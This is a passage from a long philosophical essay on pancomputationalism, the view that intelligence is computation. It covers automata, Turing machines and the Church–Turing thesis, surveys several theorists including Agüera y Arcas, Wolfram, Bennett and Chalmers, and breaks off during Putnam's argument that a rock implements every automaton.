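# Pancomputationalism about intelligence, and whether computation alone can explain cognition

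## What it means to say that intelligence is computation

Pancomputationalism about intelligence is the view that every intelligent system, from a bacterium to a person to a language model, is intelligent because of what it computes. It extends computationalism, the older and narrower view that minds, above all human minds, are computing systems whose computations explain how they think and act. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts first proposed computationalism in 1943. *Computationalism in the Philosophy of Mind* (Piccinini, 2009) reports that their main evidence was that neurons fire either fully or not at all, much as a digital switch is either on or off. By the 1960s the idea was popular in artificial intelligence, psychology and philosophy. Neuroscientists had taken it up by the 1980s, though perhaps not always with the same meaning of "computation".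 More recent theories, such as that of the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas, extend it beyond brains to living things in general and to machines.

How much the view claims depends on what computing is, and the clearest cases are some abstract machines.

### Automata and Turing machines

A computation, broadly, is a process that turns inputs and internal states into outputs by a rule that one can state apart from the material that carries it out. A very small example is a finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and a table that fixes which state follows from each state and input. Suppose the task is to receive a string of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and keep track of whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. Two states are enough:

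| Current state | Next state if the input is 0 | Next state if the input is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | Odd |
| Odd | Odd | Even |

The automaton starts in Even because it has read no 1s yet, and zero is even. Given the input 1, 0, 1, 1, it moves through Odd, Odd, Even and Odd. The final state is correct because the string contains three 1s. After a million digits, the automaton still stores only whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The task requires nothing else, so the automaton doesn't keep a count.

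The table doesn't specify a material, so different objects can carry out the same computation. A lamp with a pull cord can do it if a pull stands for 1 and a second without a pull stands for 0, because the lamp is on after an odd number of pulls. A coin that someone turns over at every 1 also works. Philosophers call the relation between the table and the lamp implementation. This relation is hard to define, and Hilary Putnam and John Searle have argued that on a loose enough definition almost any object implements almost any computation.

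A finite-state automaton has a fixed list of states, so it cannot check, for strings of every length, whether a string has exactly as many 1s as 0s. The surplus it would have to remember can outgrow any such list. The Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, adds unlimited memory. Rescorla (2015), in *The Computational Theory of Mind*, lists its parts: an endless tape of cells, a scanner that has access to one cell at a time, a finite number of machine states, and four basic operations (write a symbol, erase one, move one cell right, move one cell left). A machine table determines the next operation and the next state from only the current state and the symbol in the current cell. To compare 1s with 0s, such a machine can cross off one 1, search for a 0 to cross off, go back to the start and repeat. If no digit is left over at the end, the numbers match. The marks on the tape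 record which digits have been paired, so the machine doesn't need a separate state for each possible surplus.

A machine table is a finite list of instructions, so we can encode it on a tape. Turing proved that there is a universal machine, which takes as input the coded table of any other Turing machine and reproduces that machine's behaviour. Given the even/odd table, for example, it keeps track of parity. Ordinary computers are universal in this sense, within the limits of their time and memory.

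Turing machines can compute only a tiny portion of the functions on whole numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains that one can number all the possible machine tables first, second, third and so on, but there are too many functions to number that way.

### The Church–Turing thesis and its physical version

Turing modelled his machine on a human "computer", which in 1936 meant a clerk who did sums by rote, and asked what such a clerk could in principle calculate. The Church–Turing thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church reached independently, is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by following a definite procedure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, such a procedure has a finite number of exact instructions, yields its result in a finite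 number of steps, can be carried out by a person with paper and pencil, and takes no insight or ingenuity. Hardly anyone doubts the thesis, since logicians have made "definite procedure" exact in many quite different ways and all of them pick out the same set of functions.

Turing's thesis concerns what people can do by rote, not what brains do the rest of the time. To conclude from it that the mind is a computer, one needs the further premise that mental processes are themselves computations of this sort, which is the point in dispute. The philosopher Jack Copeland calls omitting this premise the Church–Turing fallacy. It is easy to commit, and Gualtiero Piccinini, who has written against it, found it in an encyclopedia entry published under his own name. He explains in *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?* that he had written that stored-program computers can perform any computation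 if Turing's thesis is correct, and can reproduce mental processes if McCulloch and Pitts's theory is *also* correct. The second condition was lost between submission and publication, so the printed entry said that computers can reproduce mental processes if Turing's thesis alone is correct.

The physical version looks more promising because it does cover brains. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every physical system realizable by finite means. Neither Church nor Turing proposed this, and the evidence for their thesis does not support his. It is an open empirical question whether nature contains processes that no Turing machine can simulate.

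Even if Deutsch is right, the conclusion about minds does not follow, because "simulate" has two meanings. When a universal machine simulates the even/odd automaton, it computes the same function as the automaton, which is itself a computing system. When a weather program simulates a storm, it produces an approximate description of how the storm develops. If the physical thesis uses the first meaning, it already includes the claim that everything is a digital computer, so it cannot independently support that claim. If it uses the second, a brain may be as easy to simulate as a storm without being any more of a computer than a storm is.

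Some philosophers prefer the modest physical thesis that a Turing machine can compute any function that a physical device can compute in a way people could use, with readable inputs and outputs and repeatable results. Every computing device built so far fits this thesis. But the thesis is only about what computing devices can compute, and it leaves open which things count as computing devices.

### Functionalism and computationalism

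Functionalism is another route to the view that the mind is computational. It defines a mental state by what it does, not by what it is made of. For a functionalist, pain is whatever state tends to result from damage to the body and to cause groaning, complaint and avoidance, whether it occurs in neurons or in something else. The states in the even/odd table are defined in a similar way. "Odd" is the state that the machine enters from "Even" when it reads a 1 and leaves when it reads another. Putnam drew this analogy between mental states and machine states in 1960. Piccinini's *The Mind as Neural Software?* traces his slow move from the analogy to an identity. At first Putnam declined to conclude that mental states are states of a Turing machine, and in a 1967 paper he still allowed that the mind might be "quite different and more complicated". In another paper that year, he identified mental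 states with the states of a probabilistic Turing machine, whose table gives the probability of each next step. Piccinini thinks Putnam relied partly on the success of computational psychology and partly on the belief that everything is such a machine under some description.

Putnam needed some such link because functionalism does not entail computationalism. Schwitzgebel illustrates this with the example of poison in *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism*. A poison is something that tends to sicken or kill whoever swallows it. This definition is functional but not computational, because even a perfect computer model of arsenic harms nobody. A functionalist can likewise hold that mental states require concrete effects in the world as well as the right abstract pattern of inputs and outputs.

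Computationalism does not entail functionalism either, since someone might accept that computations explain behaviour and still deny that mental states are functional by nature. Getting from functionalism to computationalism requires the added premise that all functional states are computational, and getting back requires something like the premise that the nature of mental states is entirely computational. Piccinini finds neither premise especially plausible. The combination of the two views is called computational functionalism, which *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) describes as popular among computer scientists but not universally accepted. The paper is about consciousness, but its scheme is useful more widely. Computation is only one of the five levels at which it says a system can be described. The others are the system's outward behaviour,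 its intrinsic causal structure, its life as an organism, and its interactions with its environment.

### Describing, explaining and being

The lamp with the pull cord also helps distinguish three claims about cognition that people often confuse. A program can model how the lamp's filament heats and cools, and a similar program could model a river or a planet. Each program gives a computational description of its subject, but that is no evidence that the filament, the river or the planet computes.

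The lamp is on after seven pulls because it started off, each pull flips the switch between two states, and seven is odd. This is an explanation by computation: it relies on a rule that the lamp really follows, and it would work equally well for a brass switch or a plastic one.

But the lamp is more than the rule it follows, since a coin can go through the same two states without lighting the room.

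The descriptive claim about minds is weak, and nearly every party to the debate can accept it. Computationalism proper is the explanatory claim. The claim that cognition is nothing but computation is much stronger, and a computationalist need not make it. Piccinini points out that mental states may involve something more, usually thought to be consciousness, while computation still explains behaviour in whole or in part. Much of the dispute about intelligence is over whether being intelligent is like the lamp's keeping track of parity, which anything that follows the rule really does, or like its lighting a room, which takes more than following the rule.

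The strength of the explanatory claim also depends on what counts as computation. If any production of outputs from inputs counts, every process is a computation, and we learn nothing by calling thinking one. If computation is information processing, the claim is probably true, since organisms clearly gather and use information, but it explains little about how they do so. The idea that brains work like digital computers is far more specific, and it is worth testing because it could be wrong.

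### The computing universe and the computing mind

Some people apply the idea to everything. In 1969 the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse proposed in his book *Rechnender Raum* (*Calculating Space*) that the universe itself is the product of computation. He imagined something like a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that update in discrete steps based on their neighbours' states. The word "pancomputationalism" came much later. Piccinini used it in an August 2002 draft of his dissertation, after a former teacher told him that distinguishing functionalism from computationalism made no difference because everything is a computing system anyway. The philosopher Luciano Floridi used the word in a 2004 article. He may have coined it independently, and many later writers seem to have picked it up from him.

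By then it covered several claims of very different strength. In *A Dialogue Concerning Two World Systems* (2009), Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic defends the idea that the physical universe computes, and Vincent Müller doubts it. Müller begins by ranking the possible theses from strongest to weakest. The middle column of the table below paraphrases his list. The right-hand column applies each thesis to minds alone, which he does not do.

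| | About the universe | About minds only |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | The universe is a computer. | The mind is a computer. |
| P2 | All processes are computational. | All cognitive processes are computational. |
| P3 | One can describe all processes as computational. | One can describe all cognitive processes as computational. |
| P4 | P3 holds because we have discovered that the processes are computational. | We have discovered that cognition is computational. |
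| P5 | P3 holds because describing a process as computational is all it takes to make it so. | A brain computes only in that someone describes it so. |
| P6 | P3 holds because such descriptions prove useful in scientific theory. | Computational descriptions prove useful in the science of cognition. |
| P7 | One can describe all processes *as if* they were computational. | One can talk of minds as if they computed. |

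Müller sets P3 aside as ambiguous and folds P4 into P2. He thinks P7 is probably true but only a metaphor. For P5 he cites Searle, Oron Shagrir and David Chalmers. Chalmers is an odd choice, because he holds that what a system computes depends on its causal structure, not on who describes it.

Dodig-Crnkovic accepts P1 to P6, and would accept P7 if it spoke of models instead of metaphor, as Müller has it. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if describing a process as computational is enough to make it so, then calling the universe computational is not a discovery about it. She can hold the whole list partly because she defines computing broadly, to include any manipulation of symbols or physical objects that follows physical or logical laws. Everything physical follows physical laws, so P2 becomes true almost by definition. Müller asks why anyone should call that computing. He suspects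 that much of the sympathy for pancomputationalism comes from a different idea, that one can describe all physical processes formally. An equation can formally describe a falling stone, but it takes a further argument to show that the stone computes.

Pancomputationalism about intelligence is the view that every intelligent system owes its intelligence to computation. Neither column of the table contains this view. P2 for minds is only the claim that cognition computes. If the universal P2 is true, brains compute, but so do livers and rocks, and the difference between a brain and a liver still needs explaining. A person can also accept pancomputationalism about intelligence while thinking that rocks compute nothing. Piccinini (2007), in *Computational Modelling vs. Computational Explanation*, concludes that only the strongest variety of pancomputationalism matters to the philosophy of mind,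 and that only the most trivial varieties are true.

### What there is to test

Chalmers, in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, rests the computational study of the mind on two theses. The first, computational sufficiency, is that the right kind of computational structure is enough for having a mind. The second, computational explanation, is in Egan's summary that computation provides a general framework for explaining cognitive processes and behaviour. Pancomputationalism about intelligence adds that computation is necessary for intelligence. Scientists and philosophers commonly take the explanatory thesis for granted, but Piccinini, in *Computational Explanation and Mechanistic Explanation of Mind*, warns that presupposing it before looking at the brain turns a theory into dogma. So it helps to know in advance what would count against each thesis.

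The claim that intelligence is computation can mean that computation is necessary for intelligence, that it is sufficient, or that it explains intelligence. Computation would not be necessary if some organism or material solved varied and new problems while computing only in the sense that a rock does. It would not be sufficient if some system could run the right program and still lack intelligence, perhaps because it lacked a body or the right material. Even if every intelligent system computes, the explanation of its intelligence might lie in its chemistry, body or history.

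## Theories on which every intelligent system computes

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who founded Google's Paradigms of Intelligence research group in 2023, holds that computation is necessary and sufficient for intelligence, and that it explains intelligence. In the preface to his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?*, he writes that intelligence runs on computation, so a powerful enough general-purpose computer can be intelligent if it has the right code. The research programme Antikythera hosts the full text online.

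He defines life as a self-modifying, computational state of matter that arises because evolution favours whatever persists by constructing itself, through growth, healing or reproduction. He defines intelligence as "the ability to model, predict, and influence one's future". On these definitions, every living thing is a computer and is intelligent to some degree. Large AI models also count as intelligent, because they model and predict. To reach these conclusions, he needs to argue that life requires computation and that staying alive requires prediction.

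### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

Agüera y Arcas takes his first argument from John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped design some of the earliest electronic computers. In a 1951 paper, von Neumann imagined a machine that paddles around a reservoir of floating parts, collects the ones it needs and assembles another machine like itself. A crystal copies its structure easily because its surface acts as a template for the next layer. But a machine with internal parts can't be its own template, as Agüera y Arcas points out when he retells the argument in Antikythera's *Origins*.

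So the machine needs instructions. The part that follows them is the constructor, A. It reads building steps from a tape and carries them out in order, using parts from a fixed catalogue. If the tape describes A, then A builds a second A, but the new one has no tape and can't build anything. Adding a description of the tape to the tape doesn't help, because the longer tape would need a longer description, and so on without end.

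Von Neumann escaped the regress with another part, B, a copier. B duplicates the tape symbol by symbol and doesn't act on any of the symbols, so the tape has to describe only the machinery. A builds a new A and a new B, B copies the tape, and the offspring has everything it needs to reproduce. (Von Neumann's full design also has a controller that sets A and B to work in the right order.)

The tape can also carry instructions for other machinery. If a copying error changes those instructions, the offspring is built differently and passes the change on. Agüera y Arcas thinks this is why evolution can keep producing new designs.

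Von Neumann worked this out before anyone knew the structure of DNA, and the scheme fits cells well. DNA is the tape. DNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA, is B, and ribosomes, which build proteins from coded instructions, are A. The DNA also encodes the polymerase and the ribosomes.

He also designed, on paper, a self-reproducing machine made of cells in a cellular automaton. The machine has 6,329 cells, its instruction tape has 145,315, and it takes 63 billion time steps to reproduce once. Nobody ran it until 1994 because it needs so much computing. In that run, a writing arm printed a working copy of the machine.

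### Does building yourself require computing?

Agüera y Arcas describes A and B as Turing machines and concludes that DNA is a program in the literal sense. He told Crockett (2025), in *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?*, that anything able to build more of itself from an internal code "is literally a computer".

A ribosome travels along a strand of RNA that the cell has copied from DNA, three letters at a time. If the letters are CGA, it adds the amino acid arginine to the growing protein. If they are UAG, it stops. We can state this rule without mentioning the molecules that carry it out, so the ribosome computes in the broad sense. A copier like B can be even simpler, but the ribosome is still closer to the even/odd automaton than to a Turing machine. It moves in one direction, never writes on the strand, and has to keep track of little besides whether it has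 started or stopped.

Agüera y Arcas gives two minimum requirements for general-purpose computing. Instructions must change the surroundings in a way that affects later instructions, and they must branch, so that different things happen under different conditions. The ribosome branches, but the protein it is making doesn't alter the strand it is reading. The whole cell fits the requirements better, because many proteins attach to DNA and switch genes on or off, which changes the instructions the cell uses next. Agüera y Arcas admits in an endnote that he took "poetic license" in identifying the ribosome with A, and that the cell's real constructor is more distributed.

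Self-reproduction doesn't require a universal machine either. In 1984 the computer scientist Christopher Langton dropped von Neumann's requirement that the machine be able to build anything, and designed a loop of 86 cells that copies itself. The loop can't compute arbitrary functions or build arbitrary machines. As in von Neumann's design, it both carries out and copies its instructions, which circulate around the loop.

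So the argument supports a narrower claim than the one Agüera y Arcas draws from it. Anything that reproduces from a stored description of itself has to follow the description and copy it, and both are computations in the broad sense. That doesn't mean every cell contains a universal computer. The argument also doesn't apply to things that keep going without a stored description, such as the cycles he describes of chemical reactions that speed one another up, which may have run in the pores of deep-sea vents before there were genes. In his own experiment, random code evolved into programs that copy themselves, and he suggests that the first such programs are a reasonable point to say life begins. If life begins there, it requires computation partly because he chose to define its beginning that way.

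### From staying alive to predicting

Copying its tape won't keep an organism alive when food runs out or conditions change. Agüera y Arcas told Cashin-Garbutt (2025), in *Could computation connect the origins of life and intelligence?*, that anything able to copy itself in a changing environment, especially one with other life in it, benefits from responding to that environment and making predictions.

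Agüera y Arcas's main example, in Antikythera's *Survival*, is a swimming bacterium. It can't steer, so it either runs forward or tumbles, which leaves it pointing in a random direction. The biophysicist Howard Berg and colleagues showed in the 1970s that bacteria tumble more often when the concentration of food is falling and less often when it is rising, so on average they move towards food. A bacterium is too small to compare the concentration at its two ends. Food molecules dock with receptors on its surface one at a time, so it has to estimate the concentration from how many dock in a given period. A longer period gives a more accurate estimate but blurs recent changes. Agüera y Arcas compares this estimate to a batting average, which summarises a baseball player's past hits and is useful because it helps predict the next ones.

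He uses invented numbers to show how much the bacterium can ignore. Suppose it has 100 receptors, each either occupied or empty, and a molecule stays for a millionth of a second. The receptors then produce 100 million bits per second. Which receptor a molecule hits doesn't matter, so the cell can add the receptors together, which leaves about a million bits. The exact timing doesn't matter either, so a single count each second keeps most of the useful information.

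He then writes everything the bacterium needs to know as one joint probability, P(X, H, O). X stands for what it detects outside, H for its hidden internal state (such as how much food it has stored) and O for its outputs, such as tumbling. A joint probability assigns a likelihood to every combination of the three. Given the current X and H, the probability of each output follows by division:

P(O | X, H) = P(X, H, O) / P(X, H)

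An organism that acts on these probabilities will tend to stay alive if the model assigns survival a high probability and correctly predicts the consequences of actions. Learning happens through natural selection, since bacteria with better models leave more offspring. Smaller models have an advantage too, because they use less energy.

It isn't clear whether a bacterium has such a model or only behaves as though it did. *E. coli* in effect compares its current receptor activity with a chemical record of the last few seconds. This is enough to make it tumble at the right times, and nothing in the cell has to represent the probability of every combination. One could also write down a joint probability for a thermostat's readings and outputs. Agüera y Arcas gives little weight to the distinction between competence and comprehension, because he regards explaining something in words as one more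 competence, separate from the racing driver's or the batter's. That is a fair reply about knowledge, but it means that a system needs very little to count as having a "model". The main difference between the bacterium and the thermostat is then that the bacterium keeps itself in existence.

He accepts that this makes intelligence widespread. He told the Poggio Lab at MIT that it makes little sense to call bacteria or mushrooms unintelligent, because every living thing models its environment. He also counts the Earth as alive and slightly intelligent, since its feedback loops have kept conditions suitable for life for billions of years.

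### Prediction and language models

Antikythera's *Introduction* begins its case for AI with next-word prediction. Agüera y Arcas, whose team built the models that suggest the next word on Android phones, explains there why doing this well is so hard. One of his examples is an unfinished sentence about what Jen's friends decided to do when she hadn't gone outside for days after her dog died. Completing it sensibly requires working out what her friends think she is feeling. Other sentences require arithmetic or specialist knowledge. Any test that people can put into words can be written as an unfinished sentence, so a perfect next-word predictor would pass all such tests.

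He and most other AI researchers still thought that real AI would need some extra ingredient. In 2021 he began talking to LaMDA, a large Google language model trained to predict text, and found that it could hold an interesting conversation and do a wide range of other tasks. He came to think that intelligence is equivalent to prediction, not a side effect of it. He sees gaps in current models, including long-term memory, but thinks they are probably fixable.

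The argument from tests shows less than this. Any task can become a prediction task if one asks the system to predict the right answer. Choosing a chess move, for example, becomes predicting the best move. So the fact that prediction covers every task doesn't by itself tell us how a system finds the answers. Agüera y Arcas told Crockett that the success of large language models vindicates the idea that brains evolved to predict. But his own definition of intelligence also includes influencing one's future, which a system can't do by prediction alone.

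He argues that modelling and prediction need a computational platform, and "thus intelligence needs life". This follows only if every computational platform is alive, and he acknowledges that computers generally can't reproduce, grow or heal on their own. He responds by treating people and their technology as one larger living system that does reproduce. This preserves the claim, but it means a language model's intelligence depends on the life of that larger system rather than its own.

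### What equivalence between computers covers

Agüera y Arcas's argument also requires that what a system is made of doesn't matter. He writes that Turing and his successors showed that all ways of computing are equivalent, so once a system computes, its physics is irrelevant to the computation. Whether this also holds for cells is a further question.

The mathematical result applies only to universal machines. The even/odd automaton computes too, but it can't emulate a phone. To apply the result to a cell, one must therefore first show that the cell is universal. Agüera y Arcas says that a bacterium contains a universal Turing machine because it is a self-reproducing automaton of von Neumann's kind. But Langton's loop reproduces itself without being a universal computer, so self-reproduction alone doesn't show that a bacterium is universal.

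Equivalence also ignores speed, as he acknowledges when he says an emulation may run very slowly. A slow emulation of a bacterium's chemistry would eventually give the same outputs, but a real bacterium that took an hour to respond to falling food levels could starve.

Physical effects are a further problem for Agüera y Arcas. He imagines an artificial kidney full of carbon nanotubes and says that a patient who needed one wouldn't care about the material, because it would pass "the Kidney Turing Test". It would pass because it cleans blood, and that function, like the function of Schwitzgebel's poison, isn't computational. His view therefore requires intelligence to differ from kidneys in this respect. His case is reasonable for prediction, because a forecast of rain is a real forecast whatever machine produced it, while a simulated kidney produces no real urine. Influencing the future is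 more like cleaning blood, since it requires some real connection to the world.

### Dodig-Crnkovic: cognition in every cell

Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic, whose broad notion of computing Müller questioned, starts from a similar position but reaches a different conclusion about AI. In *Cognition as Morphological/Morphogenetic Embodied Computation In Vivo*, she treats structures in nature as information and the processes that change them as computation. She calls this approach info-computational.

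*Cognition and Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2026) defines cognition as the ongoing organisation by which a living system produces itself and makes sense of its surroundings. It defines intelligence as how competently the system solves problems when conditions are new, disturbed or uncertain. On these definitions, cognition begins with single cells, and both cognition and intelligence come in degrees. The idea that living is itself a cognitive process comes from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who published a book on it in 1980.

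Many researchers in that tradition reject computational theories, which they associate with disembodied programs that shuffle symbols. Dodig-Crnkovic (2025), in *Cognition and Intelligence*, replies that their idea of computation is too narrow. She includes the rule-governed symbols of a digital computer, the pattern recognition of neural networks, and "morphological" computation, in which the form and movement of a body do some of the processing, as when a plant grows or a slime mould adapts. She also includes systems that rebuild themselves in response to their own activity, such as a flatworm regenerating lost parts. If these are all computations, then a theory of cognition can be both computational and embodied.

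In her view, current AI systems have only "engineered or derivative intelligence". They may carry out functions that resemble cognitive ones, but they aren't cognitive in the biological sense. This fits her definitions, since a language model doesn't produce or maintain itself. It fits less well with her use of functional equivalence to call very simple organisms cognitive, because a defender of AI could use the same reasoning for machines. She can answer that the relevant function is self-maintenance, which current machines lack. But then self-maintenance rather than computation separates a bacterium from a language model, since on her account everything computes.

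### Wolfram: storms and brains

The physicist Stephen Wolfram removes even that boundary. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002) he studied some of the simplest cellular automata, in which a row of black and white cells updates step by step and each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Under rule 110, one of the 256 such rules, a cell becomes black unless all three cells are black, all three are white, or only the left one is black. If we write 1 for black and 0 for white and start with a single black cell, the pattern grows leftwards as 1, 11, 111, 1101 and so on, and becomes very complicated. Matthew Cook, who worked for Wolfram, proved that rule 110 is universal, meaning that with the right starting pattern it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can.

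Wolfram reasoned that if such a simple rule can do that, universality must be common in nature. His principle of computational equivalence is that almost every process whose behaviour isn't obviously simple is as computationally sophisticated as any other. Turbulent air and brains are both candidates, and Wolfram takes seriously the saying that the weather has a mind of its own. He concludes that no abstract test separates intelligence from mere computation, and that what people recognise as intelligence depends on shared history and human purposes. He therefore sees no barrier in principle to artificial intelligence.

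The principle is a hypothesis supported by suggestive examples, but these don't show that a system carries out the computations that a mind does. Rule 110 is universal in the sense that someone could set its starting cells so that it does arithmetic, but from a random row it does no arithmetic that anyone could use. Two computers of equal power can likewise run different programs, such as a chess program and a screensaver. A storm might therefore be capable of any computation without carrying out any of those that let a person plan a journey.

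Agüera y Arcas distinguishes the storm from the planner by whether they make predictions. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, another universal cellular automaton, a pattern of five live cells called a glider moves diagonally across the grid. Anyone who recognises a glider on an otherwise empty grid can work out where it will be a million steps later without simulating them. On the predictive view, intelligence consists in finding and using such shortcuts. A bacterium makes small forecasts about food, while a storm doesn't forecast anything, however complicated it is. Wolfram's work suggests a limit to this, because he thinks many processes have no shortcuts and the only way to find out what they do is to let them run.

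### Gershenson and Bennett: intelligence in degrees

In *Intelligence as Information Processing* (2021), the computer scientist Carlos Gershenson compares brains, swarms and computers. He notes that intelligence has no agreed definition and suggests comparing systems by how they are organised instead of what they are made of. Roughly, a system counts as intelligent if it transforms information in a way that increases its "satisfaction", meaning how far it meets its goals. On this view, an ant colony can be intelligent in a way that no single ant is.

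This makes very different systems comparable, but the result depends on which goals one assigns to them. A chess program does very well if its goal is to win at chess, but whether that goal belongs to the program or its programmer remains an open question. Dodig-Crnkovic would settle that by asking whether the system maintains itself. Gershenson's account leaves more to the observer, so it can be used to rank systems for a stated purpose, but not to assess AI without one.

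Michael Timothy Bennett, another computer scientist, treats the whole environment as computational but thinks the usual picture of intelligent software is mistaken. A program does nothing until hardware interprets it, and the same code can behave differently on a different interpreter. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2024), he compares the split between software and hardware to the split between mind and body. His criticism covers AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed. AIXI favours hypotheses with short programs, but a program's length depends on the machine that runs it. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a bad choice of machine can make AIXI behave very badly.

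Bennett's alternative is pancomputational enactivism. Enactivism is the view that cognition consists in an organism's active engagement with its world. Bennett describes the environment as a set of possible states and treats anything that can be true of it as a set of those states. An organism or machine is part of this environment, and its body limits which distinctions it can make. He takes intelligence to be the ability to generalise, identify causes and adapt.

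The theory also proposes how a system should generalise. When several rules fit the examples a system has seen, a common recommendation is to pick the shortest. Bennett instead recommends the weakest, the one compatible with the most further possibilities, reasoning that an explanation should be no more specific than it has to be. He proved that if all tasks are equally likely, no alternative policy does at least as well on every task and better on some. In experiments with binary arithmetic, the weakest rules generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of the shortest ones.

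Real animals don't face all tasks equally often, and binary arithmetic is a small test. Still, Bennett disagrees substantially with Agüera y Arcas, who treats compression, prediction and understanding as closely related. On Bennett's view, nobody can assess a language model's intelligence from its code alone, because what adapts is a physical machine in a setting. He expects artificial general intelligence to be safer and more limited than theories of software superintelligence suggest. His formalism assumes that everything computes, so its success wouldn't be evidence that nature is computational.

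### Chalmers: the right organisation is enough

In the paper that contains his theses of computational sufficiency and computational explanation, Chalmers gives a more careful argument that running the right computation must produce a mind. He begins with a system's causal topology, his term for the pattern in which its parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. He calls a property organisationally invariant if it survives every change that preserves the causal topology. Digestion may not be such a property, because a stomach rebuilt from metal parts that affected one another in the same pattern might no longer digest food.

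He then argues that mental properties are of this kind. Psychological properties, such as learning and believing, depend on a state's causes and effects, though some beliefs also depend on the surroundings. (He argues separately that conscious experience is invariant as well.) A computation can specify a causal topology, and for this he uses an automaton whose overall state lists the states of its many parts, with rules for how each part's next state depends on the others. On his demanding account of implementation, a physical system implements this automaton only if its parts interact in the same pattern. So anything that implements the right computation has a mind. He defends the explanatory thesis similarly. If behaviour depends on how a system's parts affect one another, and computation is a general language for describing such patterns, then computational descriptions can explain behaviour.

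Chalmers's argument depends almost entirely on the claim that thinking isn't like digesting. Someone who believes, as Maturana and Varela did, that cognition is a way of staying alive will say that it is very like digesting, and that a copy of the pattern in silicon would leave out what matters. The argument implies that a machine would have a mind if it reproduced the causal organisation of a human brain in enough detail. Present AI systems such as language models are organised differently, and the argument doesn't establish whether their organisation is also sufficient.

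### Where the theories disagree

All six authors think that a system's intelligence depends more on what it does with information, or how it is organised, than on what it is made of, but they disagree about almost every case.

| | What makes a system intelligent | A bacterium | A current language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas | Modelling, predicting and influencing its future | Intelligent | Intelligent |
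| Dodig-Crnkovic | Competence in a living, self-maintaining system | Intelligent | Derivative intelligence only |
| Wolfram | Nothing beyond computation, except likeness to human purposes | No abstract line separates it from a brain | No abstract line separates it from a brain |
| Gershenson | Using information to meet its goals | Depends on the goals | Depends on the goals |
| Bennett | Generalising and adapting as an embodied whole | A matter of degree | A matter of degree, for the whole machine |
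| Chalmers | The right causal organisation | Left open | Left open |

These theories all hold that intelligence is computation, or something close to it, but they reach different verdicts because of what each adds to that idea. Wolfram adds almost nothing, and can distinguish a brain from a storm only by the brain's resemblance to us. The others can distinguish them on other grounds, but only by adding prediction, self-maintenance, goals, adaptation or a particular organisation, and each of these needs its own defence.

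## Whether everything computes, and whether that empties the claim

Saying that bacteria and brains are intelligent because of what they compute implies that unintelligent things don't compute the same things. If a stone performs the same computations, then computation can't explain why bacteria and brains are intelligent and the stone isn't. In 1988 Hilary Putnam published what he took to be a proof that a stone performs them.

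### Matching a thing to a table

A lamp with a pull cord has more physical states than anyone could list, since its filament can be at any temperature and its cord can hang at any angle. To say that the lamp implements the even/odd automaton, we have to sort its physical states into two groups and label one Odd and the other Even. The problem of implementation is to say what makes such a labelling correct.

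In the 1960s Putnam thought that a physical system performs a computation if its states can be labeled with the states in a machine table so that, whenever the system is in a state with one label, it goes on to a state with the label that comes next in the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the simple mapping account. The account allows any group of physical states to share a label, however odd the group, and doesn't require one physical state to follow another for any particular reason.

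### Putnam's proof on a rock

Putnam's theorem is that every ordinary open system, meaning one exposed to outside influences, realizes every finite automaton. It appears in an appendix to *Representation and Reality*, the book in which he rejected the computational functionalism he had helped found. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, quotes the proof and criticizes it in detail.

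The proof is for automata without inputs, so we have to remove the input from the even/odd automaton. If every digit it reads is a 1, we can leave the digits out, because Even always leads to Odd and Odd to Even. Starting from Even, four steps take it through Even, Odd, Even, Odd, Even. Now suppose a rock lies in the sun from 12:00 to 12:05.

Putnam assumes that the rock is never in the same total physical state twice, because light and gravity from natural clocks keep changing it slightly. Let s1 be the set of total states the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second minute, and so on up to s5. Since no total state recurs, the five sets don't overlap, and we can label them as we like.

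| Minute beginning | State of the rock | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | Even |
| 12:01 | s2 | Odd |
| 12:02 | s3 | Even |
| 12:03 | s4 | Odd |
| 12:04 | s5 | Even |

We can define physical state E as being in s1, s3 or s5, and O as being in s2 or s4. Over the five minutes the rock goes through E, O, E, O, E, and every change matches the table. For a different automaton, we would write out its run and label the minutes to match. Putnam argued that the states also cause one another. He said that a being with unlimited mathematical ability could work out that O would follow E, given the influences that reach the rock over the whole period.

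John Searle made a similar claim in 1990 with a much less technical argument. He argued that, under the right interpretation, his wall implements the word processor WordStar. He concluded more broadly that things compute only relative to an observer, and that computation isn't intrinsic to physics.

If Putnam is right, it is no use saying that a certain program is sufficient for a mind, because a rock runs that program too. The program also couldn't explain why a person can plan a journey and a rock can't.

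### What the rock would have done

Chalmers objects that Putnam considers only what the rock did and ignores what it would have done under other conditions. He doesn't object that E is a mix of states from three separate minutes and therefore not a real physical state. That objection would need a test that separates natural groups of states from unnatural ones. If having a mind is an objective matter, the test would have to be objective too, and Chalmers knows of no such test.

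If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:02, the rock would have cooled and might have entered total states that belong to none of the five collections, in which case it would have had no label. A working parity machine goes from Odd to Even on a 1 whether or not it is cloudy. Putnam's mathematician can predict the rock's next state only because he already knows which influences will reach it in the next minute, including any clouds. Chalmers points out that predicting the rock's state is no achievement once we have fixed everything that will happen to it.

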